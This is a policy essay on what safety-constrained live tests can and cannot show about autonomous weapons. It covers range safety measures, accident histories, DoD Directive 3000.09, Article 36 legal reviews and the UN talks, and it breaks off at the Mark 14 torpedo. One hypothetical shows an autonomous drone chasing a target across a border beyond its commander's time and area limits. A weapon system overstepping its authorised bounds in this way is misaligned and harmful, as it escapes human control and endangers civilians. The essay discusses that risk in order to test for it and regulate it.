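# What Safety-Constrained Live Tests Can and Cannot Show About Autonomous Weapons

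## What is a safety-constrained live test, and what is it meant to show?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target. For example, a pilot picks out a ship and fires a missile that homes in on it. The Pentagon makes this distinction in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, but Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Hall (2017), a retired Air Force colonel then working on autonomy for the US Joint Staff, points out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the United States has had defensive autonomous weapons for decades, including Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships against incoming missiles.

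A live test of an autonomous weapon is a trial of real hardware in the physical world rather than a simulation. In developmental testing, engineers and government test teams look for faults and check the weapon against its specification while the design can still change. In operational testing, which usually comes later, typical users such as soldiers or sailors operate the weapon under realistic combat conditions, and the results inform a decision to produce or field it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes both as parts of a continuous process that starts with early simulation and continues after the forces accept the system.

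A safety-constrained test is a live test whose conditions the testers have limited to protect people and property. Commanders want it to give them grounds for trust as well as a list of faults. Hall argues that troops won't use a weapon they distrust, and that trust comes more easily when a system has already demonstrated its autonomous capability in development and training. However, the Department of Defense warns that opaque software and AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios", so how much trust a test can justify depends heavily on which scenarios it includes.

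### A day on the range

Suppose a team wants to know whether a drone carrying one small guided bomb can search a five-kilometre square, find a tracked vehicle and attack it without a person choosing the target. The drone and its numbers are fictional, but the safety measures are ordinary.

Before dawn on the day of a test, staff clear the range. They close the roads, warn aircraft to stay away, search the ground for strays and count their own people into shelters, because the drone could kill anyone within its reach if it does something wrong.

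Next the team loads a **geofence**, a geographic boundary that triggers a stop, a turn back or destruction when the drone reaches it. To keep the drone over the cleared ground, the fence has to sit well inside that ground's edge. Suppose the drone is flying at 40 metres a second, 1,000 metres up, and five seconds pass before the team can make it fall. It travels 200 metres during the delay and, ignoring wind and drag, about another 570 during its fourteen-second fall. The fence therefore has to be nearly 800 metres inside the edge, which leaves the drone less room to fly than the range map shows.

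A geofence often relies on the drone's own navigation, which may be what fails. **Flight termination** therefore uses a separate receiver with its own power supply, through which a range safety officer can stop the engine or break up the airframe. It is meant for a fly-away, when a drone no longer responds to its main radio.

The **runtime monitor** is a simple, independent program that takes over from the autonomy software when the drone is about to break a safety limit. It might compare height, speed and distance to the fence with fixed limits many times a second. If the projected path crosses a limit, it might switch control to a plain routine that makes the drone climb and circle. This protects against bad commands from autonomy software that is too complex for anyone to check line by line.

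A **safety operator** handles situations that no rule covers. She watches the camera feed and can abort the attack if, for example, a surveyor's truck enters the square. If the test plan also requires her consent before the drone drops the bomb, the drone is not acting as an autonomous weapon in that test, because it cannot attack without human intervention.

The bomb is an **inert round**, a munition without its explosive charge, often carrying measuring equipment in its place. This removes the danger from blast, fragments and unexploded live bombs, but a heavy object falling fast is still dangerous to anyone beneath it. The vehicle is an uncrewed **surrogate target**, perhaps a scrapped hull with a heater where the engine used to be, pulled by a long cable.

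By mid-morning the drone has completed what testers would call a clean test. It found the hull, dropped its round within two metres of it and flew home without the monitor taking over or the operator touching her switch.

### Why testers insist on the measures

The Department of Defense observes that when a machine takes physical action without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Accidents with older, simpler equipment give those people reason to be strict.

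On 12 October 2007, during a training shoot rather than a test, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured fifteen at the army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The first press reports made it sound as if a robot had gone out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun swinging wildly and firing hundreds of shells, and ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch.

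The official account, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), is quite different. Lekota, then defence minister, told parliament that eight twin-barrelled guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, all in manual mode. In this mode the crew aims the gun and clamps it, whereas in electric mode a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries the crew has set. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots down the row in under a second. An experienced safety officer was on duty. Lekota said another battery had done the same exercise two days earlier with eight guns, each of which had fired 500 to 800 rounds successfully.

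According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a break between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. The board recommended a redesign and a new operational test.

In *Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht (2008) reported that the board and the police had ruled out both software and negligence, but also quoted Richard Young, a defence IT expert who was sure there had been negligence. Young said that the end-stops, which keep such a gun from swinging outside its arc, seemed to have been missing. Accounts also differ on the length of the burst, which Engelbrecht gives as eight shells in two seconds. Under a later minister, an opposition politician was still demanding publication of the finished report,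 according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

If the board was right, the Lohatlha accident involved no decision by a computer, so it is poor evidence about autonomy. It does give decent support for using physical stops and for keeping people out of any arc through which a gun could turn.

On 10 February 1983, while the frigate USS Antrim was testing weapons and training out of Norfolk, Virginia, a target drone skipped off the sea and struck her. It started a fire in the wardroom and the electronics spaces, and a civilian instructor died, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Antrim II (FFG-20)*. Other accounts, such as Military Wiki's *USS Antrim (FFG-20)*, add that the Phalanx gun hit the drone at close range and the debris bounced off the water into the ship. In that version, the weapon worked and the test still killed someone. The Navy's history mentions neither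 Phalanx nor debris, so the detail deserves some caution.

Live exercises with aerial targets are known to endanger people. In 2013 a malfunctioning target drone crashed into the cruiser USS Chancellorsville during a radar tracking exercise and left two sailors with minor burns, as The Maritime Executive's *Drone Crashes Into U.S. Navy Ship During Training* reported. Towing the target behind a crewed aircraft does not remove the danger. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts how in 1996 a Japanese destroyer shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a target, though both aviators survived.

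### What the weapon might do later

All these measures protect people near the test. The larger worry is what autonomous weapons might do in actual use. Hall wants safeguards against civilian casualties, premature use of force, fratricide and unintentional escalation. Most of what people fear under those headings involves one of three behaviors.

*Misidentification* means classifying a person or object that is not a lawful or intended target as a target. In December 1988 a US Navy jet fired an inert practice missile at a target hulk off the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The missile's guidance system locked onto an Indian merchant ship, the Jagvivek, and the hit killed a crewman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Missile Kills Merchant Ship’s Crewman*. The missile was semi-autonomous at most, since people had chosen the hulk as its target. The Navy had closed several thousand square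 miles of ocean to merchant vessels and said the freighter should not have been there. The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports that her captain disputed this, saying that he was on a course the Navy had given him and that 40 minutes before the hit he had received word that he was out of the danger area. Either way, the guidance error came to light because the range had not been cleared. Had the freighter not been there, the missile would presumably have hit the hulk, and the Navy would have logged a successful shot.

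*Unbounded pursuit* means searching for or chasing a target beyond the time, area or authority the commander intended. Suppose a commander sends the drone from the range to hunt for a rocket launcher in one valley for thirty minutes. The drone finds the launcher in minute twenty-eight. The launcher drives off towards a town across the border, and the drone follows because its programmers applied the time limit to the search but forgot to apply it to the chase.

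*Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, here one that autonomous weapons cause or hasten. For example, a warship's automatic gun might mistake a rival navy's surveillance drone for an attacker on a close pass and shoot it down. The rival's automatic defenses return fire, and the officers learn they are in a battle seconds after it has begun. People can also mistakenly believe they are under attack without any automation involved. On 1 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean, the carrier USS Saratoga hit the Turkish destroyer Muavenet with one or two missiles and killed five sailors. Pentagon sources told the Los Angeles Times, in *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say*, that some of the crew, awake at midnight for a drill, had thought their ship really was under attack. Turkey was an ally, which probably did much to keep the incident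 from escalating.

### The argument from missing conditions

In the range test, the drone attacked no wrong targets, chased nothing outside its assigned square and provoked nobody. The following argument is that a commander should take little comfort from this result.

1. Each dangerous behavior depends on certain conditions. Misidentification needs something that the weapon could mistake for its target. Unbounded pursuit needs a target that gets away, and room to follow it. Escalation needs an adversary who reacts.
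2. The safety measures of a live test remove those conditions.
3. A weapon prone to these behaviors will therefore pass the test about as often as a weapon free of them.
4. So a clean test is weak evidence that the behaviors will not occur in use.

Premise 2 looks plausible once each measure stands next to what it removes.

| Safety measure | What it takes out of the test |
| --- | --- |
| Cleared range | Bystanders, civilian traffic, most things to mistake for a target |
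| Geofence | Room to follow a target that leaves |
| Flight termination | Whatever would have come after a serious fault |
| Runtime monitor | Behavior beyond the safety limits |
| Safety operator | Engagements that look doubtful to a person |
| Inert round | The effects of a real strike, and any response to them |
| Surrogate target | A crew that hides, flees, deceives or shoots back |

The last row matters because a scrapped hull on a cable does not adapt, and Hall notes that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how a system will perform against an adversary who does.

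Step 3 is where "weak evidence" gets a definite meaning. Suppose an officer puts the chance that the drone has a serious tendency to misidentify at 20 percent. Suppose also that a sound drone always passes the test and a faulty one passes 99 times in 100. After a clean test, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.99}{0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.198$$

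so the officer's estimate has moved from 20 percent to 19.8. Had the test been rough enough to expose the fault half the time, the same clean result would have brought the estimate down to about 11 percent. These figures are made up. What counts is the ratio between the two pass rates, and the closer it gets to 1, the less anyone learns from a pass.

A successful safety-constrained test is still good evidence that the engine runs, the bomb releases and the guidance is accurate. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends that testers combine live trials with simulation and structured safety arguments rather than rely on one successful test. Engineers also have an old rule, "test as you fly", which calls for testing a system under the conditions in which it will be used, but range safety officers will not let testers put civilians in the target area to follow it.

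The premises can also be disputed, and which one is weakest depends on the behavior. For misidentification, it is premise 2. After clearing people off a range, the team can still park surrogate buses beside the surrogate tank, set up heated mannequins, and count how often the drone picks each. If the round is inert, a wrong choice damages only a mannequin or a surrogate bus. Whether a plywood bus looks enough like a real one to the drone's sensors is then an empirical question.

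A critic would dispute step 3 in the case of pursuit. The fence stops the drone, but the log still shows that the drone reached the fence with the target ahead of it. A weapon prone to chasing would do this repeatedly, so it would pass less often than a well-behaved one, at least if the testers give it something to chase and count such contacts as failures. A defender of the argument can reply that the log shows where the fence was but not how far the drone would have gone without it.

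Premise 1 may be wrong about escalation. It treats escalation as something a weapon does when the conditions are right, but escalation could instead be something that happens between two armed forces and their governments, rather than a property of any single weapon. If so, removing the fence, the inert round and the safety operator would not bring a live test of one drone any closer to showing escalation, and the safety measures would not be the reason the test fails to show it.

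## What do the rules require before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

The conditions missing from live tests would be much less of a problem if the rules required testers to restore them, or at least told testers what to do when they can't. In the United States, the rules are mostly internal Department of Defense policies. Elsewhere, the main requirement is a treaty obligation to check that a new weapon is lawful. Diplomats in Geneva have debated for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty.

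### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use in combat. Because it is a policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Every weapon the directive covers must go through "rigorous" checks of its hardware and software and "realistic" developmental and operational tests. Together with training and doctrine, these should give officials sufficient confidence in how the weapon will perform.

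The rules require the weapon to work as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. The range test falls well short of this because its target was a scrapped hull on a cable. A real crew would throw a net over the vehicle, jam the drone's navigation or park next to a school bus. Testers can imitate some of that safely, for instance by having another unit play the enemy and steer the surrogate target by remote control, but they can't put real children on a bus beside it.

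According to the directive, the countermeasures should be "realistic and practicable". This phrase describes what the enemy could do, and it limits how inventive the simulated enemy has to be. It does not allow testers to leave out a condition because it is dangerous. The section on testing does not allow this either, and it lists no acceptable substitutes. It mentions simulation once, as a tool for rechecking software after a change. It also calls for "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed and that arises from the way the parts interact. An analyst could presumably do some of this analysis from logs, without anyone standing near the weapon.

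Range safety rules also apply, so a test team must make its tests both realistic and safe. The directive doesn't rank these duties. When they conflict, teams will usually choose safety, because an injury on the range is immediate, while the harm from an unrealistic test appears later, if at all.

The clause on time and area addresses something very close to unbounded pursuit. A weapon should complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The imaginary drone that followed a rocket launcher across a border would break this rule. The 2012 version covered only time, and the 2023 version added area.

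The weapon must also be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense defines failure to include software errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under its definition of minimizing, developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. An unintended engagement is a use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Developers don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, because that would require a weapon that never engages anything.

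Requiring acceptable risk rather than zero risk seems fair, since a drone that never dropped its bomb would be safe but useless. But the directive doesn't define "acceptable" numerically. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

None of these clauses covers escalation. A weapon could fire only at targets its commander wanted to hit, stay within its time and area limits, and work without failure, yet still provoke a wider war.

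### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the 2012 version, testing and the other measures were to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required. In 2023 the department changed "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence".

The old wording, read literally, was impossible to satisfy because a weapon can always encounter a situation that its testers didn't think of. An official who certified that the tests had ensured good behavior was therefore either claiming too much or reading "ensure" loosely. A defender of the 2023 wording can say that it describes evidence short of proof, which an official might actually have.

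A critic can reply that the change replaces a requirement about the weapon with one about officials' opinion of it. In the range example, the clean test barely changed the officer's estimate of how likely the drone was to be faulty, so nobody could claim under the old standard that the test had ensured anything. Under the new one, people can disagree about whether the officer has sufficient confidence, and an officer under pressure to field the drone will be tempted to say that he does.

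The Department of Defense requires the plans that officials review before development to set a standard of testing that matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A drone that could kill a busload of people therefore needs stronger evidence than one that could damage a parked truck, though how much stronger is a matter of judgment.

On balance, the new wording is more honest but also easier to meet with a limited test. It also allows indirect evidence, because confidence can come from a simulation or a structured safety argument as well as from a live trial. This is probably the only workable approach for conditions too dangerous to create, but someone then has to decide how much confidence each kind of evidence deserves.

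### Testing again after a change

Software usually changes after it is tested. After a weapon's initial operational test, the Department of Defense requires further checks and tests of any change to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states.

An operating state describes what the system is doing at a given moment, such as searching, tracking or flying home. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which. Suppose an update allows a drone that is flying home to resume searching if it spots a vehicle. This changes one entry in the matrix, but the drone can now attack when its operators think it has finished. Under the directive, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order separate tests of a new state, and a change to the matrix may require another operational test of the whole system.

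Changes in the operational environment can also require more testing, even if the software stays the same. The service that owns the weapon has to watch for such changes, for example an enemy starting to move rocket launchers in livestock trucks.

The retesting clause is in some tension with another requirement: for weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that programmers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy on new data. In a war, programmers might want to update the target recognizer every week, and no range could repeat a serious live test that often. The retesting clause most protects critical safety features such as an abort command, which testers can check quickly and safely. Checking whether an update has made the drone worse at telling launchers from livestock trucks takes far longer.

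### Who has to approve

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins after engineers have settled a preliminary design. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officials' main checks differ at each stage.

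| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment over force | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within both, or makes the weapon stop or ask | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
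| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions |
| Trouble after fielding | No separate item | Programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly, and monitoring is in place |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The gaps in the right-hand column matter because officials look specifically at pursuit and at risks to bystanders only when the weapon is still largely a design. When they decide whether to approve fielding, with test results in hand, both matters fall under the general item on realistic testing. Both must still be tested, but if the tests were too safe to show anything about risks to bystanders, the list has no separate item to draw officials' attention to that.

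A weapon needs a new review if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, missions or targets, the places where forces intend to use it, or the countermeasures they expect. The list is sensible because a new environment triggers a review just as new software does.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects while an operator watches and can intervene, so Phalanx would normally qualify. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, including homing missiles that lock on after launch. Operators of these missiles rely on tactics to make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's view are the ones they chose. When the practice missile locked onto the freighter Jagvivek in 1988, its seeker evidently had more than the intended target in view. The exemption depends on operators being able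 to arrange in wartime the kind of uncluttered scene that range staff arrange for a test. Exempt weapons still have to go through realistic testing.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The duties to test the weapon and obtain a legal review still formally apply, because they come from other parts of the directive. However, under a waiver, senior officials no longer verify before fielding that the testing was done, and programs are most likely to cut testing short when the need is urgent.

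The directive comes closest to addressing dangerous conditions in its instructions to the commanders who run military operations. They must use these weapons consistently with the weapons' design, testing and certification. If testers could never create a crowded street, a commander who takes this seriously will keep the drone away from crowded streets. Limiting use in this way is a reasonable response to gaps in the tests, but it only works if the commander knows which conditions the tests left out.

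### Operational tests and the office that oversees them

In December 2024 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued more detailed requirements in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*. Trained operators must use a version of the weapon that represents what the forces will receive. Test conditions must cover the full range of relevant natural and man-made environments, including relevant extremes, and the full range of threats and targets that planners expect during the program's life. Test scenarios come from sources such as the forces' plans for using the weapon.

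Drawing test scenarios from a plan may limit what the tests reveal, because a plan describes what a commander wants to happen. Such a scenario will probably include a search of the assigned valley but not an unplanned chase into the next country.

The required threats include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, which testers can't release on a range. In place of nerve agent, for example, they spread a harmless chemical that behaves similarly, and they use the real agent only in sealed laboratories. So the instruction already covers some conditions that are too dangerous to create, and the established practice is to find a substitute and study how closely it matches the real thing. A mannequin could similarly stand in for a civilian. But chemists can measure how a substitute evaporates and compare it with the agent, whereas it is much harder to establish which features of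 a mannequin affect a target recognizer.

Planners also have some discretion. The Department of Defense qualifies several of the requirements with "as applicable" and lets planners use risk assessments to set a "defensible scope" of testing. Planners may therefore leave out a dangerous condition if they can defend the choice. This is more practical than requiring tests under every condition, but it makes the quality of the test depend on who reviews that choice.

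Federal law is stricter for the largest programs. It requires a field test under realistic combat conditions before full-rate production, and an assessment based only on simulation does not count. The law may not cover a cheap drone unless the director brings its program under oversight.

Live-fire tests measure how well a system survives attack or how well a munition destroys its target. By law, the Secretary of Defense can waive such a test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then report a plan for evaluating the system another way. Directive 3000.09 has no similar procedure for tests of how a weapon chooses targets or behaves in a chase. It would be easy to write one that required officials to name the condition they could not create, explain why, and describe the evidence they used instead.

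The director's office also published a set of manuals in December 2024, including one on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and another on checking simulations against reality. In September 2025, the department published a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. The guidebook addresses untested conditions more directly than the other documents because it recommends not relying on live trials alone. However, this is only advice, and a program manager can disregard it without breaking the directive.

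The office behind the operational test rules is now much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous government staff, and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove redundant work and save money. Testing continues because the armed services run most of the tests. But under Directive 3000.09 the office's director must evaluate whether the weapons under his oversight have met the standard for realistic tests, and he must also approve the operational test plans of major programs. With fewer people to do this work, the office is less likely to challenge a successful test that covered only a narrow set of conditions.

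### The position in late 2026

The 2023 directive still seems to be in force. In July 2026, Tan argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. Tan would be unlikely to argue that if the department had just replaced them.

Pressure to field weapons faster has grown. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, reports that he complained that war was changing faster than the process supporting it. In November he issued a memo to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of those weapons probably already qualify for the exemption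 for supervised defenses, so they would not have needed the senior review.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has gathered some evidence on whether programs follow the Pentagon's softer guidance on AI. It surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach people about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

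The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that memo from a formal instruction. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. Even so, the answers about monitoring are a bad sign. An autonomous weapon that goes through senior review must have a monitoring regime before it is fielded, and monitoring matters most when the live tests did not cover some conditions.

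Congress could turn some of these requirements into law. The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which is not yet binding, contains rules on autonomous weapons, including one for an incident repository. A shared record of engagements that went wrong would provide evidence from conditions that no test range can reproduce, but only after the damage had been done.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

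Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. Lawyers usually take it to cover the weapon's normal, expected use rather than every possible misuse.

A reviewer has to find out whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether a commander can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The last of these depends mostly on the rifleman when the weapon is a rifle. Software does part of that work in an autonomous weapon, so the reviewer needs to know how well the software can distinguish a tank from a bus and under what conditions it can no longer do so.

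More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey, which all make armed drones, are not. American lawyers have nevertheless reviewed new weapons since the 1970s as a matter of national policy. Directive 3000.09 requires them to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and modifications to them, against all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

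Reviewers rarely run tests themselves. Engineers write the test plan, usually to find out whether the weapon meets its contract, and the reviewing lawyer receives the results. For the drone, she might get forty reports of an inert bomb landing within two metres of a hull in an empty square. She can't use them to work out how often the drone would pick a farm tractor in a village, and by then the team may have spent its test budget.

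How much the lawyer can do about this depends partly on when the review takes place. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, presented work on buying military AI at a March 2026 event listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In its note for the event, SIPRI describes procurement as the phase in which buyers specify how people will interact with the weapon, and in which legal reviews and assurance work take place. If so, a lawyer who gets involved before the specification is finished can ask for tractors on the test range. The preliminary American review gives her a chance to do this before formal development begins.

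Article 36 doesn't prescribe any particular test. A state must still determine whether using the weapon would be prohibited, even in conditions too dangerous to create in a test. Because the treaty refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve the drone for open desert while finding no basis for approving it in towns. The article doesn't require this much care, and a state doesn't have to publish the result, so few outsiders can tell how often a lack of test data has led to a restriction.

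A definition that UN experts adopted in September 2026 could make reviews even harder. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" and capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination may change from one attack to the next. A drone might spot the target in one attack and a ground radar in another. Sari adds that states might have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon because it could feed into an autonomous attack, though he finds it unclear whether the experts intended this. Reviewers would then have to decide which combinations need test data, since a clean result for one is weak evidence about another.

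### The talks in Geneva

Those experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and whose members decide by consensus. Their provisional text from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers testing in more detail than Article 36 does. Under this text, states should understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects in different circumstances, and should do so through testing that includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects and engages targets.

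This draft at least named simulation as a way to test weapons in conditions that nobody can create. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to delegates in March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It said more complex systems could not reliably be tested like this. The coalition also wanted to delete the word "significant", so that states could not dismiss a change as too small to review.

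The objection to simulation is probably too broad. Testers can run a complex system thousands of times this way and find real faults, even if they can't show that none remain. The objection to the word "significant" is stronger, because the developer who made a change will often also judge its size, and a small change to a target recognizer can have unexpected effects.

Under the GGE on LAWS text, states should also limit how long a weapon operates, how far it ranges and how many engagements it carries out, confine it to a defined perimeter, and make sure they can deactivate it in time. These limits could narrow the gap between test and use by making use more like the test. However, a perimeter doesn't remove the civilians inside it, so it helps more with pursuit than with misidentification.

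The experts agreed on their final report in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report affirms the need for human control and judgment, but criticizes Russia, the United States and others for weakening it. The final version drops references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four were already missing from the December draft, and Stop Killer Robots had asked for them to be restored.

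These omissions matter for testing because developers can still fix a weapon cheaply during design and development, and reliability is one of the main things that tests measure. If a rule covers only use, the commander has to find out whether the weapon is fit for a particular place. Defenders of the narrower text can answer that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon and that parties to Additional Protocol I must already review weapons during development. They can also argue that a demanding treaty without the leading military powers would not bind the states whose weapons worry people most. The argument about reviews is weaker for the United States, whose reviews rest on a policy that it can change by itself.

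Before the treaty's review conference in November, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, but the conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to do so. States agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should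 be legally binding, so a treaty remains possible.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Under Directive 3000.09, officials can approve a weapon whose behavior in some conditions nobody has observed, as long as they have sufficient confidence in it. A strict version of the Red Cross proposal would prohibit that weapon if the state couldn't predict the behavior, no matter how good its reasons for not running the test. The effect of the ban would depend on how "unpredictable" is defined, since too strict a definition would cover almost any complex machine and a loose one would require little more than sufficient confidence.

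## Do safety devices change the weapon being tested?

Under the Pentagon's rules, the weapon in an operational test should represent the one the forces will receive. On a range, though, it usually lacks a live warhead and carries equipment that soldiers won't use, such as a termination receiver and measuring instruments. Even if testers could recreate every missing condition on the range, the weapon itself would still differ slightly from the one the forces receive.

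### Test as you fly

The rule "test as you fly", or "test like you fly", comes from spaceflight, where engineers can rarely repair anything after launch. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US military on space programs, turned the slogan into a procedure after a string of missions failed. According to GSAW's workshop page *Working Group C*, Julie White, one of the corporation's engineers, had studied faults in orbit and found that more realistic ground tests could have caught many of them. White (2010), in *Test Like You Fly*, listed more than a dozen loosely related phrases then in use and warned that a program's claim to follow the principle meant little until someone checked how it did so.

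White and Tilney (2016), in *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems*, distinguish whether a system meets its written requirements from whether it can carry out its mission from start to finish. They write that some missions met every requirement on the ground but failed early in flight. A standard acoustic test, for example, exposes a spacecraft to constant noise for 60 seconds, whereas a launch can last up to an hour, with changing noise and sudden shocks. Testing as you fly means using the mission's actual hardware, software, people and procedures, in the real order and at the real speed.

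Nobody can do all of that on the ground, so the procedure also requires a list of exceptions, which are differences between the test and the mission. For each exception, the team asks which flaws it could hide, what the worst outcome would be, and whether a flaw might appear only in combination with something else. The team then looks for another way to find those flaws. White and Tilney let teams drop exceptions that have no credible link to a serious failure, which keeps the list short enough to use.

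NASA engineers have proposed a similar process for the Artemis moon missions. In *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, Gill, Gurecki and colleagues grade each test setup from A (real flight hardware connected to real flight hardware) to D (one off-the-shelf emulator connected to another). All exceptions go into one searchable database, and managers must accept or reject each one. Gill and colleagues stress that approving an exception does not reduce the risk. They worry about the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet.

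White and Tilney's account of WIRE, a NASA satellite launched on 4 March 1999, shows how a protective part can hide a fault. WIRE carried an infrared telescope cooled by frozen hydrogen. Small explosive charges were meant to release the telescope's cover later in the mission. A chip in the control box behaved erratically when switched on after several hours without power. In orbit, it armed and fired the charges within 14 milliseconds of being switched on. The cover came off too early, the hydrogen rushed out, and the satellite tumbled, which ended the mission.

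On the ground, testers had used a simulator in place of the charges. It had a 23-millisecond delay to protect its relay contacts, and the false command ended before the delay did, so the simulator recorded nothing. Tests of the control box alone had also missed the fault, because their power supply built up voltage too slowly and nobody had left the box unpowered for long enough.

Safety equipment can make the tested weapon differ from the one used in combat. Replacing the warhead with a lighter measuring kit shifts the weapon's balance, a termination receiver adds an antenna and a battery, and a monitor that shares the main processor slows the other programs. Testers may also disable the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. Many of these changes are harmless, and some make the test harder than combat, since a drone that can fly with an extra kilogram of radios can presumably fly without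 them. Changes are dangerous when they make the weapon behave better in the test than it will in combat.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had done well in tests. It was meant to pass under a ship's keel, where a magnetic exploder would sense the steel hull and set off the warhead. If the torpedo hit the hull instead, a contact exploder would fire.

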